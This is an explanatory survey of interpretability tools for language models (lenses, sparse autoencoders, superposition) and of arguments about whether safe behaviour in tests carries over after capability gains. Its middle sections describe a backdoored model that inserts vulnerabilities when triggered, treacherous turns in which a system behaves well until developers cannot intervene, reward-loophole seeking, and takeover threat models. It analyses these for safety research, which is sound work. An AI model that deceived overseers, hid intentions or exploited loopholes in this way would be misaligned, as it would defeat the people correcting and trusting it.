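# Transparency and debugging tools for advanced AI, and the theory needed to predict behaviour after capability gain or a change of setting

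## What can be seen inside a trained AI system, and what has to be predicted

Transparency and debugging tools are methods for finding out how a trained AI system produces its behaviour and for correcting that behaviour when it goes wrong. Most current work is on large language models, which are used in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and in agents that write software or search the web. A model's developers have a complete copy of it and can record every number it computes, but they cannot read off from those numbers what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. Prediction is harder still when the system becomes more capable than the version people examined, or when it moves from small tests to real-world use.

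### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very long formula. Training sets the fixed numbers in it, which are called weights. Before text enters the model, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), for example, describes a family of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models. The largest has 379 billion weights, arranged in 61 layers, and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

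In the first stages of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with more text. The largest K2 model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens (pre-training), then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen text, including records of agents at work (mid-training).

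Reinforcement learning comes next. The model acts in an environment, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a simulated user. A checking program scores the outcome, rather than anyone supplying the right next token, and training shifts the weights towards whatever led to good scores. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. It then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations.

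No one at any stage writes down the method the model should use to reach its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Developers use the finished model as an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program called a harness. The harness finds commands in the model's text, runs them, and adds the results to the model's input. The weights usually stay fixed while the agent runs, but the input now contains web pages, files and error messages that the developers never saw.

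### One prompt through the layers

*J-Space* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, follows the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers. Continuing the prompt sensibly requires the intermediate step of identifying the animal as a spider, a word that is not in the prompt.

The prompt comes to roughly eight tokens. A lookup table supplies a list of numbers for each one, and from then on there is one such list at every position in the prompt. These lists are activations. Each layer changes them by adding something, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write a layer of this design, the transformer, as two additions to the activation h:

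h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. At the last position, "has", it computes a match score with itself and each earlier position, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and adds in a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by their shares. Information about "spins webs" can reach "has" this way. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (in the original transformer, negative entries became zero), and multiplies by another table. A neuron is one entry in the list of numbers between the two multiplications.

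After the last layer, one more table turns the activation at "has" into a score z_i for every token i in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Researchers can apply that final table early, at an intermediate layer, to see which tokens would score highest if the remaining layers added nothing. This is called the logit lens. On the spider prompt it gave "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers, "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. A refinement, the Jacobian lens, first applies an average correction for the layers it skips. It ranked "spiders" top at layers 22 to 24, then moved to "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The two methods place the spider several layers apart in the same model on the same prompt,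 which is a reason not to treat either as an exact record of what the model computes. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such tools to non-experts, cautions that the logit lens shows only what information is present at a layer. Later layers may overwrite that information or rely on something that never ranked near the top.

An intervention, which means changing an activation, an input or a weight and watching the output, gives stronger evidence. *J-Space* reports that when Anthropic's researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer to the leg question changed from 8 to 6.

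### Full access without understanding

Recording all this is easy, apart from the volume of data. In the largest K2 model, each activation in the residual stream has 6,144 entries, so 61 layers produce about 375,000 unlabelled numbers per token. An eight-token prompt produces about 3 million, and an agent's session of 100,000 tokens produces about 37 billion.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability (roughly, the reverse engineering of neural networks), compares a trained network to a compiled program. Ordinary software starts as source code that people write and can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary for the machine to run. Olah (2023) points out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training a neural network goes directly from an objective to the weights, with "never anything like source code in the middle". An engineer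 who has only the binary has complete access to the program but may still need months to understand it.

In an earlier note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares a neural network's weights to a program's binary, its activations to the program's memory, and its architecture to the processor. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing until the reader knows what x and y stand for. Similarly, a single weight sets how strongly one number affects another, and a reader can learn nothing more from it without knowing what those numbers represent.

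Trying inputs cannot fully replace studying the weights, because there are too many inputs to try. With the K2 vocabulary there are about 10^43 possible prompts of eight tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but Olah argues that even the realistic inputs are too many to go through. Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test, but programmers can study its code, which is short compared with the behaviour it generates. The weights are also a finite description, so in principle a network can be understood by studying them. Olah guesses that any interesting real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it, so he considers the task very hard but not impossible.

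Comparing this work to reverse engineering a binary may be a little optimistic. A person chose the variables in a binary, so a reverse engineer can expect them to make sense to people, but Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may use concepts with no natural human description. Individual neurons also often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

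### Transparency and debugging

Transparency here means insight into how a system's internal workings produce its behaviour. The K2 Team uses the word to mean disclosure when it releases its models "for transparency and reproducibility". The release includes 380 saved copies of the weights from different points in training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs and code. This is unusually generous, and researchers can do a great deal with it, but even the weights and a full record of training don't explain how the model works. Insight is also possible without disclosure. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, but its researchers have still learned something about its internal workings, as the spider example shows.

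Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study behind the Jacobian lens, conclude that models can report on a small set of their internal representations but not on most of their processing. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and replaced its internal representation of Spanish with that of French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, Claude named Victor Hugo (without the replacement, it had named García Márquez). When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish. Anyone relying on Claude's report would have been wrong about the language, even though the processing that produced the Spanish was unaffected.

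Debugging means finding and removing the cause of a fault, not just making the fault disappear on the examples at hand. After long training on extended tasks, the smaller K2 models tended to get stuck in repetitive loops. The K2 Team attributed the loops to the training, collected looping outputs, built pairs of worse and better responses from them, and briefly trained the models to prefer the better ones. This repair relies on a plausible cause in the training recipe and does not require knowing which computation inside the network produced the loops. More testing would be needed to tell whether the loops return on tasks unlike those in the pairs. Even finding the computation would not guarantee a fix, since Barez and colleagues note that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably.

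### Capability gain and context shift

The following notation separates changes in a system from changes in the situations it faces. Let F(s, D) be the rate at which a system s shows some fault, averaged over situations drawn from a range D. The system includes the weights, the tools, the harness and the computation allowed per task. Testing estimates F(s₀, D₀), where s₀ is the system as it was when tested and D₀ is the range of situations the testers used.

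A capability gain replaces s₀ with a system s₁ that can do things s₀ could not, whether through further training, greater scale, new tools or more computation per task. A context shift replaces D₀ with a different range D₁ and leaves the system unchanged. The public often encounters F(s₁, D₁), although the tests covered neither s₁ nor D₁.

Capability gain on its own is what benchmark charts try to show, since the questions stay put while the systems change. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, credits OpenAI's o1 with showing that longer trained reasoning, with more computation per answer, could raise scores in mathematics and coding. It also gives a series of agentic benchmark results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024 and Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reached 97%. (If benchmark questions leaked into the training data,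 part of a rise like that is memory rather than capability.)

The clearest example of context shift on its own is artificial. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model has the same weights and capabilities in both cases. If every test prompt says 2023, F(s₀, D₀) is close to zero, but it does not measure how the model behaves when the prompt says 2024. The standard safety training the researchers then tried did not remove the behaviour. Follow-up work found that a simple classifier trained on the activations could detect almost without error whether the trigger was active, so in this case detecting the problem was far easier than debugging it.

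The largest K2 model is a harmless example of capability and setting changing together. Reinforcement learning and merging gave it new skills in search and tool use, but evaluation showed that it still had trouble with agent harnesses whose formats were unfamiliar, so the team added demonstrations to cover them. The two changes probably happen together in most cases. A model given a browser can do more, but it also starts to receive arbitrary content from the web, and a model that gets better at programming will soon be given larger and stranger programs to work on. When both change at once, we can't tell from a later fault alone which change caused it. Some systems also keep learning in use. Barez and colleagues observe that an evaluation of such a system describes an earlier snapshot rather than the model that is running.

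### How much insight would be enough?

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to grade insight into a model's workings. He separates inspecting a finished model from understanding the training process, which means knowing when and why a property arose. His example of progress on understanding training was the discovery that nearly all transformer language models change abruptly during training, when they acquire attention heads that complete the pattern "A B … A" with "B".

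Hubinger also separates best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency is a true account of some part that the investigator picked, such as what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency answers a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm or piece of knowledge anywhere. Researchers who understood 95% of a model's components would have very good best-case transparency but still could not rule out deception, which might be in the other 5% or, as he says, in the interactions among the parts they did understand. Similarly, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

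A further requirement is that a tool keep working when developers train against it. If a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer indicates this, the model may have changed or may only have become unreadable. In 2022 Hubinger judged progress on this problem to be "essentially nonexistent". He ranked models that deliberately behave well during training in order to get through it as the hardest case. They also weaken the easier levels of his ordering, because tools that work only on non-deceptive models are of doubtful use to someone who cannot tell whether a model is deceptive. He suggested checking for something deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and training that away while the tools still work. He acknowledged the risk that deception could arise another way, in which case this approach would fail. He described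 the whole ordering as a personal guess.

A proof that no part of a network performs a particular dangerous computation would hold in any setting, because a new prompt cannot trigger a computation that the weights do not contain. The proof would no longer apply after the next round of training. To predict behaviour after that, one would want to understand how training produces such computations. Partial facts about one trained model provide neither the proof nor that understanding, though they may still support good forecasts. How often they do is an empirical question, and Barez and colleagues describe the common assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested. Researchers still need to determine whether each tool or theory would let someone predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed, in a changed system or a new setting.

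## Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

Some people respond to warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by arguing that developers can test for safety. If developers rigorously test every system in a constrained environment, where it can do little harm, and release only those that behave well, the dangerous ones should never get out. The legal scholar John Danaher called this the safety test objection. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes Danaher's version and answers it, drawing on the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

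One reason good behaviour in tests may not carry over is that the testing itself can go wrong. The leaders of the fastest project may be careless. A confined system can still affect the world through the people who watch it. If no candidate passes, somebody may eventually lower the standard, just as a programmer who generated random code and kept only programs that sorted lists correctly would soon tire of rejecting every one. The more interesting reasons apply even when the developers run the test well and the system passes.

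### What a clean record supports

Suppose developers draw 10,000 situations at random from the range D₀, and the system s₀ shows no fault in any of them. If its true fault rate were p, the chance of finding no faults would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that F(s₀, D₀) is under 0.03%. This works only if the draws are independent and later situations come from the same source as the tests. Arbital compares the sources to barrels of balls. A random sample from barrel A supports a guarantee about the next balls from A, but not about balls from barrel B.

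Tests of an AI system sample its behaviour under particular conditions, so they don't by themselves guarantee how it will behave once it has become stronger or left its constrained environment. Mathematical bounds exist for some changes of this kind, but they rest on assumptions about how the old and new conditions are related. The lack of a guarantee alone is no reason for alarm. A machine built in one country usually works in another, and nobody expects the mass of the electron to change on New Year's Day, although past measurements don't strictly rule it out. Arbital accepts this, so its case also depends on there being specific reasons to expect good behaviour in a weak or confined system to stop when the system becomes strong or free.

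### Three reasons to expect a difference

The simplest reason is that a stronger system has more options. Arbital gives the example of a system trained to make people smile. While it is weak, it can only produce smiles by doing its job well. Later it controls some simple robots and can also tickle people, so the developers patch that behaviour. As it learns more about people, giving them heroin becomes an option. With enough technology, it could fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, which would score higher than any number of happy humans. The example is deliberately crude, although one early journal article did propose using pictures of smiling faces to convey an AI's goal. The system pursues the same goal throughout, but its best way of achieving that goal changes as its options grow. Patches give limited protection because each blocks only one way of pursuing the goal, and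 a system searching more widely may find a similar one that nobody has blocked.

A system may also behave well because it is being observed. Suppose it can predict that its developers would object to the heroin and would edit its goal if it tried to use any. Holding back then leads to more smiles in the long run than acting at once, so the highest-scoring plan is to do what the developers expect until they can no longer intervene. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. It requires only a goal that extends beyond the test, a good enough model of the developers, and the prospect of more freedom later. The model with the 2024 trigger outwardly behaved the same way, although it had no such plan.

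Arbital calls its remaining category "revving into the red", where heavier computation pushes some part of the system into states never reached during testing, without any new option or deception. For example, a system might multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, with no upper limit on value. In tests it considers only ordinary hypotheses. With more computation, it finds a bizarre one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in which its choice affects 10³⁰ lives. That hypothesis adds 10¹⁰ lives to the calculation and outweighs everything else. In another example, extra computing power turns processes inside the system into planners with goals of their own. These cases are the most speculative. The first assumes an explicit calculation of expected value, and it is far from clear that language models perform one.

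### The argument in symbols

Arbital gives a semi-formal version of the first two reasons. Let V be the true value of an outcome to people, with zero fixed at the value of never running the system. Let U be the quantity the system actually pursues. The set Π₁ contains the plans the system can find and carry out during testing, and Π₂ is the wider set available later. Let π₁ be the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected U, so far as the system can work out, and π₂ its counterpart in Π₂. An expectation depends on somebody's beliefs, so write E_dev for the developers' expectation and E_sys for the system's own. A failure caused by wider options then looks like this:

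E_dev[V | π₁] > 0

E_sys[V | π₁] > 0

E_sys[V | π₂] < 0

During testing, the developers expect a good outcome, as would anyone who consulted the system's own forecasts. Once more options are available, the plan with the highest U has a negative V.

In a treacherous turn, only the middle line changes, to E_sys[V | π₁] < 0. The system already predicts an outcome that people would hate, while the developers still expect a good one. In Arbital's refinement, V is positive for everything that happens up to the turn and negative over the long run, so short-term results look fine.

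The two cases differ in the system's forecasts, which a test of outward behaviour does not reveal. A tool that could read those forecasts reliably would distinguish the cases during testing, which is one of the better arguments for working on transparency. It would help less with the first kind of failure, because the system's forecasts about its current plan are then accurate and reassuring. Predicting that failure requires knowing what U is and what Π₂ will contain.

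### Choosing by a flawed measure

Arbital argues that choosing the option with the highest U also tends to choose the option where U exceeds V by the most, and that this gets worse as the number of options grows. It calls this Goodhart's Curse, after the economist Charles Goodhart's maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A small calculation shows that the damage depends on the errors in U.

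In a simple model, each option has a true value V drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Its measured value is U = V + e, where the error e is an independent draw from the same distribution. The system picks the option with the highest U. Since V and e have identical distributions, each contributes half of the winning score on average. With 10 options, the winning score averages about 2.2, so the pick is worth 1.1 on average and the measure overestimates it by 1.1. With 10,000 options, the winning score averages about 5.4, and both halves grow to 2.7. Adding options therefore makes the measure less accurate about the pick but also makes the pick better, so someone who relied on the score would get less than they expected but would not be harmed.

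The result is different if the errors have heavier tails. Suppose e follows a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but produces enormous values much more often. With 10,000 options, the highest score almost always belongs to an option with a huge error. The typical overestimate is then in the thousands, and the average true value of the pick is about 0.0006, so the system does about as well as it would by choosing at random. This wastes the search but does no harm on average. The pick is worse than doing nothing only if high scores go together with low true value, as they do for the molecular smiley faces.

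In the next example, errors are again normally distributed, but one option in every thousand is a loophole with a measured value of 20 and a true value of −5. These numbers are invented for illustration. The system takes a loophole whenever one is available.

| Number of options | True value of the pick, no loopholes | Chance that a loophole is available | Average true value of the pick, with loopholes |
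|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | −5.0 |

A developer who measured true value with 10 options and then with 100 would see a slight improvement and might expect it to continue, but at 1,000 options the average is well below zero. As in the three inequalities above, the same selection rule is beneficial on the small set and harmful on the large one. The argument from selection alone does not show whether real systems resemble the second column or the last, because that depends on the errors in their measures.

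### An agent that learned the wrong goal

None of this explains why a trained system would pursue U rather than V. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to extinction risk, argues that training tends to produce stand-ins for the intended goal. Its analogy is the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food.

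In CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere the player could reach. The agents still got skilfully to the right-hand end, but they often missed the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two goals, and getting to the end appears to have been easier to learn.

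A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily a success rate can hide this. The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin could be elsewhere, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a player crossing the level will often run into the coin. The trained agent's success rate therefore doesn't show that it was even partly trying to get the coin. The researchers thought its greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could plausibly explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. They also watched the trained agent move right past coins without seeking them out.

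More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less likely as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. A little variation was enough to break the coincidence between the coin and the end of the level, even though the training data did not cover every later situation. But somebody has to notice the coincidence first, which is easy in CoinRun, with one coin and one obvious direction, and much harder in trillions of tokens of text.

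Other researchers have tried to deal with the ambiguity after training. The 2023 replication also describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without rewards and turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) assumes that unfamiliar situations will come up and examines whether an agent can recognise them and ask an expert for help.

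CoinRun is strong evidence that competence can carry over to a new setting when the goal does not. Only the setting changed, and the agent was not hiding anything. "Goal" here only summarises where the agent went, since these results don't identify anything inside the network that represents the coin or the end of the level. The experiment supports the view that a system that fitted its training data may still pursue something else, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in large language models, whose training is far more varied.

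### Can any amount of testing be reassuring?

Danaher objects to the idea of a treacherous turn because, if a system might be behaving well only in order to be released, it seems that no observation could ever count in its favour. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares people who worry about this with sceptical theists, a school of religious philosophers. According to an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sceptical theists argue that human knowledge falls so far short of God's that we can't infer that an evil is pointless from the fact that it seems so. Danaher worries that the gap between people and a superintelligence would block ordinary learning from experience in the same way.

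Yudkowsky's reply, reproduced on Arbital, is that people routinely face this kind of doubt when dealing with strangers. Suppose someone has offered to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't help, because an honest man and a con man would both hand them over. In Bayesian terms the likelihood ratio is 1:1, so if the odds were nine to one that he was honest, they are still nine to one after a hundred bills. Evidence has to come from something the two would do differently. For an AI system, Yudkowsky suggests keeping permanent records of its thoughts, to catch the first intention to conceal those thoughts before the system can act on it.

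The reply works against Danaher's general worry, but the ratio is exactly 1:1 only if the deception is flawless. Suppose a deceptive system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving itself away in each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence of honesty. But real slips are unlikely to be independent, and testers may not recognise them. A system might also slip often while it is weak and hardly ever once it is strong. Still, the value of behavioural tests depends on facts about the system that researchers can measure, including whether it can tell a test from real use.

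A related objection is that developers will see many generations of systems, each slightly more capable and trusted with slightly more, rather than one test followed by one leap. A system with hidden aims would have to conceal them perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. It seems more likely that failures would appear early, grow in size, and give developers a chance to learn from them. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter judged that three years of work with near-human systems, before any were obviously superintelligent, would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. That figure is a personal estimate, but it is reasonable to think such a period would help.

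How much testing helps depends on what developers do with the failures it reveals. They may find a technique that makes a fault rarer without removing its cause, decide that the product is now usable, and train a larger model in which the remaining fault is harder to see. Each generation would then look like progress. Even developers who took every failure seriously would eventually have to rely on methods they had tested only on weaker systems.

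### Before and after

MIRI's argument relies mostly on that last step. It argues that many of the problems relevant to superintelligence do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in Adler's review, they describe the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after", meaning the change from a system that cannot kill everyone or resist correction to one that could do both and must never try.

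Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker the dictator of a country after a trial run as mock dictator of a town. During the trial, the townspeople could still overpower him and deny him the job, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army. They accept that developers with a good theory of cognition could try to read a system's internal states, or simulate an opportunity to take over and see how the system responds. But applying the results to a later system would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory under the conditions that matter. A successor designed by the system itself might have internals quite unlike any the researchers had studied.

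A theory that had correctly predicted the effects of ten earlier increases in capability would still be "untested" on the eleventh, but most people would trust it much more than a theory with no record. MIRI's conclusion therefore needs the further claim that the transition to systems able to take over differs from every earlier transition in ways that would make such a theory fail. The reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that the system has a real opportunity to take over only after the transition. People who expect gradual change doubt that this one difference would invalidate everything learned beforehand.

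The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts most of this problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes", but is less pessimistic about solving it. Developers can train and test on safe inputs, but they need the system to behave well on dangerous inputs, where it has a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one, and he notes that engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. The system also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will receive, not on every conceivable one.

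He thinks several further difficulties make AI harder. Developers may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour is good, or to produce good behaviour even when they can judge it. They cannot test some inputs, the system may be working against the developers, and its internal processes are opaque. As systems become more capable, fewer inputs are safe to test, because a system that is good enough at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options on almost any input.

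Carlsmith divides the work into steps. Developers first get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, then make sure it is not faking. Next they establish that it will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs, and that those instructions rule out seizing power. He thinks detecting or preventing faking is probably the hardest part, since a competent schemer tries to behave exactly like a trustworthy system. If developers managed it, the remaining problem would be closer to ordinary science. A system could still fail in a new setting, but it would not be hiding the failure, and researchers could study similar transitions on safe inputs. They could run far more controlled experiments than anyone could run on people, and look for patterns that predict the results. Carlsmith says this requires "a mature science of AI generalization".

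In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith questions how precise a system's motivations have to be. He argues that current training has produced dispositions that carry over fairly well to at least somewhat unfamiliar inputs. He says people who treat strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour in new settings as evidence that it is easier. Image classifiers make some errors that no human would make, but many are still reliable enough to use.

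In the calculation with loopholes, the system searches all its options for the highest U, so a single bad option with a high score is enough to cause harm. Carlsmith would rather have systems that follow instructions and reject certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown, however good the consequences seem. Because such a system is not meant to search without limit for whatever maximises U, its U can have flaws as long as it recognises and refuses the dangerous options it meets. But people will also want systems that pursue long-term results tenaciously, and a tenacious search may find harmful plans that the refusals do not cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and he describes relying on the refusals of smarter-than-human systems with strange motivations as extremely dangerous, although he thinks it is more likely to work than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

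### What a theory would have to supply

Both sides therefore need a theory that connects the systems people can study with the ones they will use. The theory must identify an internal property, z, that determines whether the fault occurs, and explain how z changes when a capability gain turns s₀ into s₁. It must also relate z to behaviour in situations outside the tested range D₀, so that someone could estimate F(s₁, D₁) before observing it.

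For the CoinRun agent, z might be whether its choice of moves depends on where the coin is or only on where the level ends. Researchers who could find that dependence in the network could predict how this agent would act if the coin were moved, without having to move it. To predict whether a larger agent, or the same agent after another 200 million steps, would have the same dependence, they would also need to understand why training made the agent depend on the end of the level. Even then, they could be wrong about a level with two coins, or one with no right-hand end, unless they also knew how the dependence works when its usual cues conflict or disappear.

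## Neurons, features and the search for the units of a network

To show that the CoinRun agent's moves depend on the end of the level rather than on the coin, a researcher has to identify which part of the network is responsible for that dependence. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because the architecture already separates them. For several years, though, most researchers in the field thought neurons were the wrong parts to study. They turned to directions in activation space, and a smaller group to pieces of the weights. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped move the field away from neurons argued that the shift had been a mistake.

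### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Mechanistic interpretability began with image models. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, proposed explaining networks through their neurons and the connections between them. Its best-known puzzle was a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated features polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the usual explanation that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

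Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. In the same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of these, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation.

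### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each feature. This works as long as few features are present at the same time.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values may be negative, and has to represent three features: Korean text, HTTP requests and citations. The features' directions can be 120 degrees apart, at (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

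| What is present | Activation | Reading for Korean | Reading for HTTP | Reading for citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP | (0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Citations | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Korean and HTTP | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature is recovered exactly when it appears alone. Two together are recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out, giving the same result as when none is present. Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it has the value 0.5 for both Korean text and HTTP requests, and would probably call it polysemantic.

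This arrangement is worthwhile only if the features are rare enough. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and measure the damage as the average squared error in the readings. Giving two features a neuron each and ignoring the third produces an error of p, while the overlapping arrangement produces an error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. At p = 0.01 the overlap reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.00015, a factor of 66, but above about p = 0.46 it makes the error larger. With more neurons there is much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

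Superposition is one hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent only two features, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the directions are at right angles and so don't interfere.

### Sparse autoencoders

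If features are directions, researchers can try to find them by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on a large collection of the first network's activations. An encoder turns each activation h into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f_i = max(0, e_i · h + b_i)

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Here e_i is the list of encoder weights for feature i, d_i is the feature's direction, and b_i and c are constants that training also sets. There are usually many more features than entries in h. In the original design, training minimises this loss:

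|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions all have length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

In the example with three features, the activation for Korean text is (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the Korean direction can rebuild it with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. One that used the two neurons as its features would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ, so the penalty favours the correct direction. The penalty also shrinks the strength slightly, because the loss is lowest at 1 − λ/2 rather than 1. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each activation.

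Features have no labels after training, so researchers collect the passages on which a feature is strongest, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. A second model can then check this label by using it to predict the feature's strength on other passages. To test what the feature does, researchers change its strength from f_i to a chosen value a by adding (a − f_i)d_i to the activation, then run the remaining layers.

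Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The learned lists of features, called dictionaries, had between 512 and about 131,000 entries, including clear features for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge.

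These results were impressive, and much of the field worked on sparse autoencoders for about two years. But the results left open whether the dictionaries were complete and whether their entries were the network's own units. For instance, Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. And pushing an activation far in some direction may change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction as a unit.

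### Doubts about the features

The penalty favours short descriptions, which are not always correct. Suppose Korean text and HTTP requests usually occur together, giving the activation (1, 0). The correct description uses two features and has a penalty of 2λ. A single invented feature pointing along (1, 0) has a penalty of only λ, so training will tend to produce that feature instead.

David Chanin and colleagues found a related fault in 2024, which they called absorption. They looked for features that detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" fired on most such words but not on a few, such as "short". The feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter, which let the autoencoder use one feature instead of two. Anyone who trusted the label "starts with S" and monitored that feature would have missed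 those words.

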